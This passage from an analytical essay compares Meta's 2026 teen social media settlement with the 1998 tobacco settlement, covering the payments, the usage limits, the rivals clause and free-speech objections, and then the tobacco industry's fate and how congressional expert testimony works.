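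### What Meta owes

Official accounts of Meta's payments differ, as Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, pointed out on the day. The District of Columbia gave the guaranteed sum as $12.1 billion, Connecticut as $12.19 billion and Meta as $12.7 billion. PPC Land worked through the schedules attached to the settlement, and its totals match Connecticut's figure:

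- Guaranteed instalments come to $1.166 billion a year for ten years, or $11.66 billion.
- Meta also pays $75 million towards the states' legal costs and $459 million for older complaints about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which brings the guaranteed total to $12.19 billion.
- Conditional instalments could add $5.02 billion, for a maximum of $17.21 billion.

Meta puts the total at about $18 billion. That figure probably includes Texas's separate deal for more than $1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reaches the same total by adding the Texas deal.

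The $459 million for Cambridge Analytica is small compared with New Mexico's $25 billion judgment over the same scandal. Most of the participating governments share the $459 million, averaging less than $10 million each. They will receive their money, however, while New Mexico still has to win an appeal to collect.

States can spend the instalments on youth crisis lines, after-school programmes, counselling or grants to schools, among other things. The settlement lists these uses but doesn't require any of them. In California, the legislature and governor will decide how to use much of the money, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

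### What changes for teenagers

Meta has six months from 27 August 2026, until late February 2027, to introduce most of the changes. The main change is a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, counted across Facebook, Instagram and all of a teenager's linked accounts. Only a supervising parent can relax it. Messaging and watching videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards the limit.

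A second default blocks teenagers from both apps between midnight and 6 a.m., although they can still send messages. Meta must also silence most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and hide the number of likes. It must stop teenagers from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and it must answer 90 percent of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

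The limits for minors work only if Meta knows which users are under 18. Within a year, it must estimate the age of every user in the participating states instead of relying on the birth date people type in. Some methods estimate age from a face, and others check an identity document. A method bought from another company may misclassify as adults no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds and no more than 3 percent of those aged 13 to 15. The misclassified teenagers could escape the limits without trying to. For methods Meta builds itself, the targets are looser at first.

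An independent auditor, chosen jointly by the states and Meta, will check Meta's compliance. It can examine internal documents and raw data and take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The accounting firm in the tobacco settlement only calculated what the companies owed.

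Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. That is a loss of transparency compared with 1998, when the cigarette makers had to put their internal documents online. California's summary of the Meta terms lists no similar public archive. Parents and researchers may never learn whether the limits reduced use.

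### Approval by the court

The settlement took effect as a consent judgment, a settlement entered as a court order so that a judge can enforce it. The parties sent it to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers early on 26 August, and she entered it later that day. She had doubts and, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, asked how teenagers might get round the parental controls and what would happen to those whose parents would not or could not supervise their accounts. But she said she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak".

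The terms partly address her question about parents. A teenager with no supervising parent cannot relax the default limits. The harder problem is a teenager who passes as an adult or gets an older friend to act as the parent.

Her order covers the federal case. Participating states outside that case need their own consent judgments, and Meta does not have to pay a state its instalments until that state's judgment is in force.

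Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement provides that its terms set no standard of care and create no precedent for states that are not party to it. In 1998 the states gave up their own claims against the tobacco companies and, as far as the law allowed, those of their cities and counties, but the Meta settlement does not resolve pending suits by school districts and local governments, or thousands by individuals. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from these lawsuits and would not succeed.

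### Competitors outside the 1998 agreement

A small cigarette maker that stayed out of the 1998 tobacco settlement could have undercut the companies that signed it, because it had no settlement payments to recover from its customers. The signatories therefore secured a provision called the non-participating manufacturer adjustment.

Each year the accounting firm compared the signatories' combined market share with their share in 1997. They bore the first two percentage points of any loss themselves. For each further point, their payment fell by 3 percent, provided that a firm of economists found the settlement had been a significant factor in the loss. A fall of five points would therefore cut the payment by 9 percent. (A different formula applied to losses above about 17 points.)

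A state could avoid the cut to its payments by passing and diligently enforcing a law to offset the price advantage of companies outside the agreement. The law required those companies to put money into escrow for every cigarette they sold, as security for future claims. States that failed to enforce their laws had to absorb the reductions that the diligent states avoided, and could lose up to a whole year's payment.

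### Meta's rivals clause

Meta's conditional $5 billion depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Each must become subject to limits like Meta's through a settlement with the state concerned, a state or federal law, or a voluntary change certified by an auditor. Their age checks must be as strict as Meta's, and an outside auditor must monitor them for at least five years. If all three meet these conditions, Meta's limits also tighten. The night block widens to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and each app gets a limit of one hour a day. A teenager who uses only Instagram would lose half her allowed time, but one who uses both apps could still spend two hours in total.

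For Meta to make its conditional payments to a state, any of the three companies with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe that state at least as much. In practice, this exempts Snap, whose profits have never come close to that threshold. The condition can also be met across a group of states. A state that does not meet the conditions within the ten years permanently loses its share, about $662 million for California.

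Under both the tobacco and Meta settlements, the states receive less money if competitors stay outside the deal. The cigarette makers owed the full amount unless they could show that they had lost market share, whereas Meta owes the lower amount even if it loses no teenage users to TikTok. Gioino writes that the tobacco clause "worked the opposite way", because it lowered payments when signatories lost customers to companies outside the deal, but the difference is smaller than that suggests.

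Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the clause a bounty for imposing rules on Meta's competitors and says she has found no precedent for it. The tobacco escrow laws are fairly similar, since states had to act against the signatories' competitors to protect their own payments. But those laws only required companies to set money aside, and legislatures had to pass them in public. Meta's clause rewards states for changing how other companies' products work, and an attorney general can do that through another private settlement.

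Meta's argument for the clause has some merit. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps", so limits on one company may send them to another. The technology newsletter Platformer compared the arrangement to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by holding out even though all would gain from cooperating. It scorned Meta for presenting this as moral leadership and argued that Congress should decide such matters.

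Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, raised a different concern in Hendrix (2026), *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*. He called the settlement a "Trojan horse" that steers the country towards industry self-regulation and makes it harder for new kinds of platform to compete. The clause applies beyond the three named rivals. It would cover a new video-sharing and social app once at least 5 million American teenagers used it each month, for an average of 30 minutes a day. That threshold protects small start-ups, so the concern is stronger for a successful newcomer, which would have to meet rules that Meta had negotiated for itself.

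The conditional money may never arrive. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the payments were likely, since the other companies were not parties to the case. The lawyers replied that states were already suing those companies or considering laws that would bind them. The tobacco settlement is a discouraging precedent. After 2003 its signatories owed $300 million a year for public education only if they held at least 99.05 percent of the market, and they soon fell below that level.

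### Texas, Florida and TikTok

New Mexico, Texas and Florida stayed out of the joint settlement. New Mexico had won its own cases. Texas negotiated a separate deal worth a little over $30 per resident, compared with about $39 guaranteed to California, so it did not obviously gain by negotiating alone. Florida is still suing Meta, and its attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". Minnesota took a similar risk against the cigarette makers and won better terms near the end of its trial. But Florida could lose, and a jury verdict in its favour would face appeals like those delaying New Mexico's money.

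TikTok settled with Alabama in late September. It agreed to limits for teenagers that resemble Meta's, in places word for word, although Keller considers them considerably weaker. Alabama gets $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Alabama's attorney general therefore has a financial interest in persuading colleagues that the deal is good, whether or not its terms help children. Meta's settlement instead rewards states for bringing in other companies.

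The agreement alone does not trigger Meta's extra payments to Alabama. Snap and YouTube would also have to accept equivalent limits in the state, and if Keller is right about TikTok's terms, those terms may not count as equivalent to Meta's.

YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled some similar lawsuits by late August, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), and TikTok had reached a separate $400 million settlement with the federal Justice Department that week. Those agreements did not commit YouTube or Snap to Meta's terms with the states. Keller's comparison of the state settlements, published on 11 November, covers only Meta's and TikTok's, which suggests that YouTube and Snap had not reached similar settlements by then. TikTok has shown little enthusiasm for Meta's campaign to recruit it, and reportedly refused to run Meta's advertisements about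 it.

### The size of the payments

Meta will pay at most $17.1 billion over ten years, an average of $1.71 billion a year. That is about 0.85 percent of its 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The guaranteed part alone averages about 0.6 percent of that revenue a year. Meta's advertising brought in $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it brings in $1.71 billion in less than three days.

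The tobacco companies' $206 billion over 25 years averages about $8.2 billion a year. At the baseline of 476 billion cigarettes, or nearly 24 billion packets, this was about 35 cents a packet, or about 17 percent of the retail price of around $2. The manufacturers received only part of that price. If their US sales were between $25 billion and $30 billion, a rough estimate, the payments were about 30 percent of sales.

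| | Average payment a year | Yearly sales | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers | $8.2 billion | $25–30 billion (US, estimated) | about 30% |
| Meta, maximum | $1.71 billion | $201 billion (worldwide) | 0.85% |
| Meta, guaranteed | $1.22 billion | $201 billion (worldwide) | 0.6% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference because Meta's revenue is worldwide, while the cigarette figure covers only the United States. But even if only two-fifths of Meta's revenue came from Americans, its maximum payment would be about 2 percent of that amount, and the tobacco settlement would still be proportionally about 14 times as large. The cigarette makers could recover their payments by raising prices, so they did not necessarily lose more than Meta would.

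Gioino reports that Meta had warned damages in the states' case could exceed $1.4 trillion. The settlement is little more than 1 percent of that amount, which no court was likely to award. Even in New Mexico's privacy case, the judge cut the maximum penalty by nearly nine-tenths. Still, Meta removed a very large risk for about three months' profit, a figure cited in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). Laura Marquez-Garrett of the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families suing the platforms, told Jackson that product changes and transparency would matter more than the money in the long run.

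### Whether the limits are too weak

If the money barely hurts Meta, the case for the settlement depends on the changes to its platforms. Shahid (2026) argues in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* that these changes are too weak to make this a Big Tobacco moment. Teenagers can still scroll the same endless, personalised feed for two hours a day. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineer who testified for the states, compared this to allowing someone two hours of cigarettes a day. Shahid would have banned targeted advertising to minors and divided the feed into pages to give users natural stopping points.

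She also objects to how much the settlement leaves to choice. Teenagers get a chronological feed of accounts they follow, or have autoplay turned off, only if they or their parents change the settings. Most people keep the defaults, and Adam Mosseri testified at the trial that Instagram had struggled to get teenagers to use its optional "Take a Break" feature. The settlement hides likes and imposes the night block automatically, so the parties could have made the other protections automatic too. The obvious explanation for why they didn't is that a personalised feed holds people's attention, which Meta sells to advertisers.

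An automatic switch to chronological feeds might have disappointed critics too. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that users dislike these feeds and researchers don't consider them the best alternative. She would rather let people choose the subjects and accounts they want recommended.

Supporters reply that the realistic alternative was years of appeals. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, stressed that the protections would arrive within months, with "no more waiting". Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that the deal was imperfect but included many protections her organisation had long sought. She would still have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more of what Meta knew. Calvert (2026) writes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*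 that settlements are compromises and rarely satisfy advocacy groups.

The time limit is also stricter than the one New Mexico won in court, which allows about three hours a day. Shahid's criticism is persuasive about the feed, but the 1998 agreement, which critics hold up as the standard, did even less to make its product less addictive. It did not require cigarette makers to remove any nicotine. The effect of Meta's limits will depend on how many teenagers currently exceed two hours and what they do when the app locks them out.

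### The free-speech objection

Other critics think the settlement goes too far. Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the child-safety laws states have proposed and many of the claims attorneys general have brought. A settlement lets states get similar results without passing a law or winning a case. The people the Meta settlement affects, including children, had no part in the negotiations and no real opportunity to object.

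David Greene, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes the settlement's effects on users in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (Techdirt, 2026). Every user in the participating states, including adults, has to go through an age check. Meta will treat new users who refuse as teenagers after two weeks, even if they have said they are adults. Greene thinks this threatens anonymity and makes Meta collect more information about people when the states should have pressed it to collect less. Parents who want to relax a limit must supervise the account, which gives them a lot of information about their child's online life.

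He also fears that attorneys general could use the settlement to enforce Meta's rules on "age-inappropriate" content. Meta has already had trouble applying those rules without hiding information about sexuality and reproductive health. A state official hostile to that information could press Meta to hide more of it.

The legal answer depends on consent, because the First Amendment restrains governments, while a company may limit its own service or give up its own rights in a settlement. Marquez-Garrett told Jackson that "private parties can do what they want," which is too simple, since the states are not private parties and a federal court can enforce the terms. But Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who shares several of Greene's concerns, told Jackson that the constitutional questions were largely closed. She was not sure that anyone could challenge the settlement,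 even a user whose speech it restricts.

The tobacco settlement used the same route. In 1998 the cigarette makers voluntarily gave up billboards, a restriction the states could not have imposed by law. Three years later, in *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly*, the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts rules against outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds. It held that federal law overrode the rules for cigarettes and that the rules for cigars and smokeless tobacco violated the First Amendment.

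But the objection is stronger against the Meta deal. A cigarette company that agreed to take down its billboards gave up its own right to advertise, while Meta agreed to limits on when its users can read and post. Those users have their own First Amendment rights, which Meta had little reason to defend once the price was acceptable.

The attorneys general have mostly defended the settlement as a remedy for the harm they alleged. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states and Meta told the court that experienced lawyers had negotiated for more than two years and that the changes directly addressed the alleged violations. They asked the judge to find the agreement fair, reasonable and consistent with the law, and she did. Their argument was little more than a page long and did not discuss users' First Amendment rights, an issue neither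 side had an interest in raising because both were asking for approval.

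## What happened to cigarette companies and smoking after 1998

Americans buy far fewer cigarettes than they did in 1998, but the companies that make them have survived. Philip Morris, the market leader, sells less than a third as many cigarettes in the United States as it did then. Its earnings from them have about doubled in dollars, which is a slight increase after inflation.

| | Around 1998 | Latest |
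|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes sold in the US | 458.6 billion | 173.5 billion (2022) |
| Adults who smoke | 23.3% (2000) | 9.1% (2025) |
| Students who smoked in the past month | 36% (1997, high school) | 1.4% (2025, middle and high school) |
| Average price of a packet | about $2.15 | about $8 (2023) |
| Philip Morris's US cigarette sales | 227.6 billion | about 69 billion (2024) |
| Philip Morris's US operating profit from smoking products | $5.2 billion, before settlement charges and one-off costs | $11.0 billion (2025), after settlement payments |

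The national sales figures come from the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). The adult smoking rates come from the American Lung Association's *Key Findings* and Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo's *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (2026). The latest student figure, from the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey*, includes children as young as 11, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall. Even so, very few American students now smoke cigarettes.

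### How smokers paid for the settlement

In November 1998 Philip Morris raised its wholesale price by 45 cents a packet, and its competitors made similar increases. The increases were enough to cover the payments to the 46 states, which averaged about 35 cents a packet. By 2000 a packet cost smokers around $3.

Cigarette companies could pass this cost on to smokers without losing many sales. Economists usually estimate that a 10 percent price rise cuts cigarette purchases by only about 4 percent, so it increases the companies' revenue. Purchases fall so little because many smokers are addicted. Each company that signed the settlement also owed roughly the same amount per cigarette, so none could gain much by holding its price down.

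The results were visible within a year. In the third quarter of 1999, Philip Morris sold 10.6 percent fewer cigarettes in the United States than a year earlier, according to CNN Money's *Philip Morris 3Q in line* (1999). Yet its operating earnings for the first nine months rose slightly, from $6.0 billion to $6.1 billion. (Those earnings also include its food, beer and foreign cigarette businesses.)

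The companies also changed how they competed. Their spending on outdoor advertising fell from $295 million in 1998 to $9 million in 2000, as the settlement required them to take down billboards. But their total spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, and 71 percent of the 2003 total went to price discounts. A company could raise its list price and offer discounts where smokers might otherwise have quit or switched brands. According to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*, price promotion still made up 93 percent of the industry's marketing spending in 2019.

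### Profits and shareholder returns

Philip Morris's parent company renamed itself Altria in 2003. In 2024 it made about $3.15 in operating profit on each packet of cigarettes it sold in the United States, up from about 46 cents in 1998. The 2024 figure includes a small cigar business. The state settlements cost the company about $1 a packet that year. So Philip Morris raised prices enough to recover the settlement cost, then kept raising them to increase its profit.

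Altria's operating profit from smoking products still rose by 1.5 percent in 2025, even though revenue from them fell by 3 percent, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The company returned about $8 billion to shareholders that year. Across the wider market, American shops had by September 2025 sold 8.3 percent fewer cigarettes than a year earlier but taken only 3.3 percent less money for them, according to NACS Magazine's *Are Cigarettes Losing Their Grip?* (2025). The average cigarette therefore cost about 5 percent more.

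Philip Morris's shares lost more than half their value in 1999, when a Florida jury found against the industry in a class action and the Justice Department filed its racketeering suit. At the next annual meeting, the chairman, Geoffrey Bible, said the company had come through the year in very good shape but that "the performance of our stock has not reflected this strength", the trade news site Just Food (2000) reported. During 2000 the company bought back 138 million shares for $3.6 billion, or about $26 each, and raised its annual dividend to $2.12 a share, according to Just Food. Anyone who bought at that price got about 8 percent a year from dividends alone, which supports Bible's point.

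Altria later gave its shareholders separate stakes in the food company Kraft and in Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes abroad. A share worth about $53 at the end of 1998 was worth roughly $290 by the middle of 2025, including those stakes but not dividends. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose about fivefold over the same period, slightly less than the shares, and counting dividends would widen the gap. A share bought for $26 in 2000 grew about elevenfold. But well over half of the $290 comes from Philip Morris International, whose customers were never covered by the American settlement.

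Cigarette makers can't always raise prices fast enough to make up for lost customers. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* compares companies around the world and finds that most maintained or increased their inflation-adjusted profit per cigarette between 2008 and 2016. Over the next seven years, that profit fell by 29 percent at Japan Tobacco and 52 percent at the Indonesian company Gudang Garam.

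### How much the settlement reduced smoking

US cigarette sales peaked at 636.5 billion in 1981, then fell by about 1.9 percent a year until 1998 and by 4 percent a year from then until 2022. Causes other than the settlement contributed to the faster decline. WTOP's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026) attributes the long decline in smoking to taxes, price rises, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing attitudes to smoking in public.

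The settlement reduced smoking most clearly by raising the price of cigarettes. Manufacturers' sales fell by 10.3 percent in 1999, the largest yearly fall since at least 1963, and then rose slightly in 2000. Part of the 1999 fall probably came from wholesalers running down their stocks, because the Department of Agriculture estimated that the number of cigarettes smoked fell by only 6.5 percent. In 2009 Congress raised the federal cigarette tax by 61.6 cents a packet, and sales fell by 9.9 percent in a year. A price rise seems to have had much the same effect whether a settlement or a tax caused it.

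Douglas Levy and Ellen Meara tested the effect of the 1998 price rise in *The effect of the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement on prenatal smoking* (2006), using records of about 10 million births between 1996 and early 2000 and allowing for the existing downward trend in smoking. Earlier research implied that this price rise, about 21 percent, would reduce smoking during pregnancy by between 7 and 21 percent. The actual reduction was much smaller. Pregnant women may differ from other smokers, since those who find it easiest to quit have often done so already, but the result is a reason not to credit the settlement with the whole fall in smoking after 1998.

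The settlement also paid for "truth", an advertising campaign aimed at teenagers. Smoking among American students fell from 25.3 to 18 percent between 1999 and 2002. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared parts of the country where the advertisements ran more and less often, and attributed about 22 percent of that fall to the campaign. If they are right, it kept roughly 1.6 percent of students from smoking, which is a large effect for advertising. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* concludes that a later phase of the campaign was also good value, but staff of Truth Initiative, which runs the campaign, wrote much of that study.

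Adult smoking fell fastest long after the settlement. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* puts the decline at 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2012 and 0.6 points a year from 2013 to 2019, after e-cigarettes had become popular. A price rise in 1998 can hardly explain the change, though the timing doesn't prove that vaping caused it. Many people also switched products without giving up nicotine. In 2025, 6.7 percent of adults and 5.2 percent of students used e-cigarettes.

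The settlement therefore probably caused much of the drop in sales in 1999 and a small part of the drop since. The documents it made public also helped campaigners argue for the taxes and smoking bans that followed, so it may have reduced sales indirectly too, though that effect is harder to measure.

### How states came to depend on the payments

The states had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, but the settlement let them spend the money on anything. The Government Accountability Office, which audits public spending for Congress, reported in 2007 that the 46 states had put 3.5 percent of the money into tobacco control between 2000 and 2005, and 22.9 percent into covering budget shortfalls. By 2019 states were collecting about $27 billion a year from the settlement and tobacco taxes combined, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calculated that they spent 2.4 percent of it on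 preventing smoking and helping smokers quit.

*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* compares the strength of states' tobacco policies between 1999 and 2006. States that received more settlement money per resident tended to have weaker policies. This is only a correlation, but it is the opposite of what the settlement's supporters had hoped.

Many states sold bonds to investors, taking a lump sum in return for some or all of their settlement income over the following decades. On some of these bonds, the interest builds up unpaid until the bonds mature. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found in 2014 that state and local governments had promised to repay $64 billion on bonds of this kind that had raised only $3 billion.

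The bonds also changed the states' incentives. The companies' payments shrink as people smoke less, and with most of the bonds, investors rather than taxpayers bear the loss if the payments run short. A state that had sold its future income therefore stood to lose less money if an anti-smoking campaign succeeded. But it had usually spent the lump sum already, and a few states had promised to make up any shortfall.

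An Illinois case in 2003 showed how far the states' interests had moved towards the industry's. A judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and told it to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might then be unable to make its next settlement payment to the states, due within weeks. More than thirty state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond, although the states had been the company's most dangerous opponents five years earlier. They were protecting their states' budgets, as their job arguably required. The judge reduced the bond, and the Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the award.

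States also protected the signatories from cheap competition. Their escrow laws required companies outside the settlement to deposit about 19 cents for every packet sold in 1999, rising to about 38 cents from 2007, plus inflation. At first, a small manufacturer could get most of its deposit back by selling in only a few states, because each state could keep no more than its own share of what the manufacturer would have owed under the national settlement. Cheap brands used this loophole to undercut the signatories. States began rewriting their laws in 2003 to close it.

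The states' income is now falling anyway. The settlements cost Altria about $3.5 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025.

### The FDA loses and regains its authority

The 1998 settlement left the question of federal regulation open. In 1996 the FDA had claimed authority over cigarettes by treating nicotine as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it. The cigarette makers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favour.

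Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, accepted that tobacco was perhaps the most serious threat to public health in the country. But she reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them, because the law required it to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market and it had found cigarettes unsafe. Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale, so she concluded that it could not have meant to give the FDA that authority. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that nicotine plainly fitted the law's definition of a drug, and that the agency could choose a milder remedy than a ban.

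The ruling meant that only Congress could give the FDA authority over tobacco, and it did so in 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The law let the agency restrict marketing, review new products before sale and set standards for what cigarettes contain. The act itself banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol. The FDA may order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero, and it may not ban all cigarettes.

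Companies could keep selling any unmodified product that had been on the market on 15 February 2007. A new or modified product needs the FDA's permission. Manufacturers can get it by showing that the product is much like an existing one, or by submitting evidence that allowing it would protect public health.

Regulators have used these powers slowly. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The agency issued a rule in 2020 requiring cigarette packets to carry pictures of smoking's effects, but manufacturers challenged it in several courts, and a federal judge in Georgia struck it down in August 2025. The FDA has appealed. In January 2025 it also proposed limiting nicotine so that cigarettes would be barely addictive, if at all. Altria expects that process to take years. The federal government has also cut other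 work on smoking. In April 2025 it closed the Office on Smoking and Health at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to *FDA releases 2025 NYTS data without any analysis*.

### Why a market leader may want regulation

Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids both supported the 2009 law. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Within months of its passage, Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies, but not Philip Morris, sued over its marketing restrictions.

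The nickname referred to a real advantage. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and Marlboro alone had more than a third of the market. Limits on advertising hurt a challenger more than a leader, because smokers already know the leading brand and a challenger has to persuade them to switch. The rules on new products also favor the leader. Marlboro was already on sale in 2007, while a newcomer has to pay for an application and wait for an answer. A large company can also spread the cost of scientists and lawyers over billions of packets.

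Philip Morris had other motives for supporting regulation. *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, 2005), a study of internal company papers, found that executives worried that the company's bad reputation was damaging its share price, political influence and employees' morale. They hoped that accepting regulation would make the company look responsible. They also hoped it would help in lawsuits, since a federal regulator could lend respectability to the company's old defence that smoking is a risk informed adults choose to take.

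A law that helps the leading company can also improve its customers' health, and health groups judged this one worth having. Philip Morris did not get a monopoly, and its share of the cigarette market had slipped to about 46 percent by 2024.

Altria's experience with e-cigarettes suggests that regulation helps a market leader only if the regulator enforces the rules against everyone. The FDA has refused the great majority of applications to sell e-cigarettes, but companies sell unauthorised ones anyway. Altria's chief executive told investors that illicit products made up more than 70 percent of the market, according to CSP Daily News' *Altria's fourth-quarter revenues dip*. In 2025 Altria wrote down its e-cigarette business by $2.1 billion, which it blamed mostly on weak enforcement.

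### Meta's share price after its 2026 losses

Meta's shares rose by about 1 percent on 26 August 2026, the day the company announced its settlement. *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (The News International, 2026) attributes the rise to investors' relief that the trial was over and that Meta could go on targeting its advertising as before. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement is 12x the second largest big tech privacy* (Hong, 2026) put the maximum payment at 1.17 percent of Meta's $1.46 trillion market value. A 1 percent rise adds about $15 billion to that value, more than the guaranteed part of the settlement.

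The lawsuits may still have harmed Meta. A share price responds to the difference between the news and what investors expected. If fear of a huge verdict had already lowered Meta's share price, a settlement could raise it and still leave the company worse off than if nobody had sued. Large companies' shares also often move by 1 percent in a day for no clear reason. To isolate the effect of the lawsuits, an analyst would need to examine every day on which the legal risk changed, including the days of the March verdicts, and subtract the movement of the wider market.

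Even a careful measurement would show only what investors believed at the time. In 1999 they thought Philip Morris was in serious trouble, and those who sold missed one of the better investments of the next 25 years. Investors in Meta could be making the opposite mistake by underestimating the company's legal trouble. Thousands of private suits are still open. New Mexico's privacy judgment, which came a month after the settlement, equals about 1.7 percent of Meta's August market value, though an appeal may reduce it.

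## How expert testimony shapes what legislators do

Congress gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General first reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Legislators had plenty of expert advice in those years, but cigarette companies were paying some of the experts, and committees often couldn't tell which ones. Legislators face a further difficulty with AI because many of the people who know most about the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

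### Who testifies and what they must disclose

Experts usually reach Congress through committee hearings. Committee staff and members suggest witnesses, but the chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whom to invite. Since 1970 the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Most people testify willingly, and a committee can subpoena those who refuse.

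In the House, witnesses from outside government must file a form listing any federal grants or foreign government payments related to the subject of the hearing. They must also say whether they hold a position of legal responsibility, such as a directorship, in an organisation with an interest in that subject. A professor doesn't have to disclose on the form whether a company pays for her laboratory. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

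A hearing can change the wording of a bill, for instance when a witness points out that a definition covers too much. Its effect on votes is harder to establish, because a chair who wants a bill to pass will invite people who favour it. Strong supporting testimony may therefore be a result of the bill's prospects rather than a cause.

Testimony also goes into a permanent public record, which lawyers can later compare with a company's internal documents. Lying to Congress is a crime even for a witness who hasn't taken an oath. In the federal racketeering case, the cigarette companies argued that the constitutional right to petition the government protected what they had told Congress. The appeals court held that this right does not protect deliberate falsehoods.

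### Whom Congress hears

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses, covering 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials made up a quarter of the witnesses, corporations and trade associations together about 15 percent, and universities and think tanks 8.5 percent. Nearly 30,000 witnesses appeared before House committees in 1977 and 1978, and the number testifying in Congress has since fallen by about four-fifths.

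Ban and colleagues compared what different witnesses contribute by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 onwards. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The gap was small, about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. The method measures how witnesses talk, so a misleading witness who uses analytical language could also score highly.

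They also found that when a committee was exploring a subject without a bill, it invited more officials, researchers and corporations. Once there was a bill, it turned to trade associations, labour unions and membership groups, which could tell legislators who would support or oppose the bill. Companies therefore tend to be heard while legislators are still working out what the problem is, which may be a better time to influence them than after the committee chair has taken a position.

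Party politics also affects which witnesses committees choose. When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses from federal agencies was 2.6 percentage points lower, and the share from universities and think tanks was about two points higher. The drop in agency witnesses was concentrated in subjects the president cared about. Committees were giving up some of their best-informed witnesses because those witnesses worked for a president of the other party.

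### The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment

For two decades Congress also had its own technical experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study new technologies for its committees. The OTA's staff wrote reports and helped committees find outside scientists and decide whom to believe when the scientists disagreed. In 1995 a new Republican majority in the House, elected on a promise to shrink government, ended the OTA's funding.

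Ban and colleagues tested whether committees made up for the loss of the OTA by inviting more outside scientists. They compared the two House committees that had used the OTA most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with committees that had hardly used it. Before 1995, researchers averaged 7.3 percent of witnesses. On the two committees, their share then fell, relative to the other committees, by at least a quarter of that figure. Ban and colleagues suggest that the committees no longer had enough staff to find and prepare scientific witnesses, since the House had cut committee staff at the same time.

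The evidence is suggestive, but the test group was only two committees, and their chairs also changed in 1995. Thomas Bliley of Virginia, a strong defender of the tobacco industry, took over Energy and Commerce and may have wanted different witnesses. The study also doesn't show that companies took the scientists' places. But a committee that has lost its own experts and hears from fewer independent ones has to take more of what companies tell it on trust.

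### How cigarette companies used scientists

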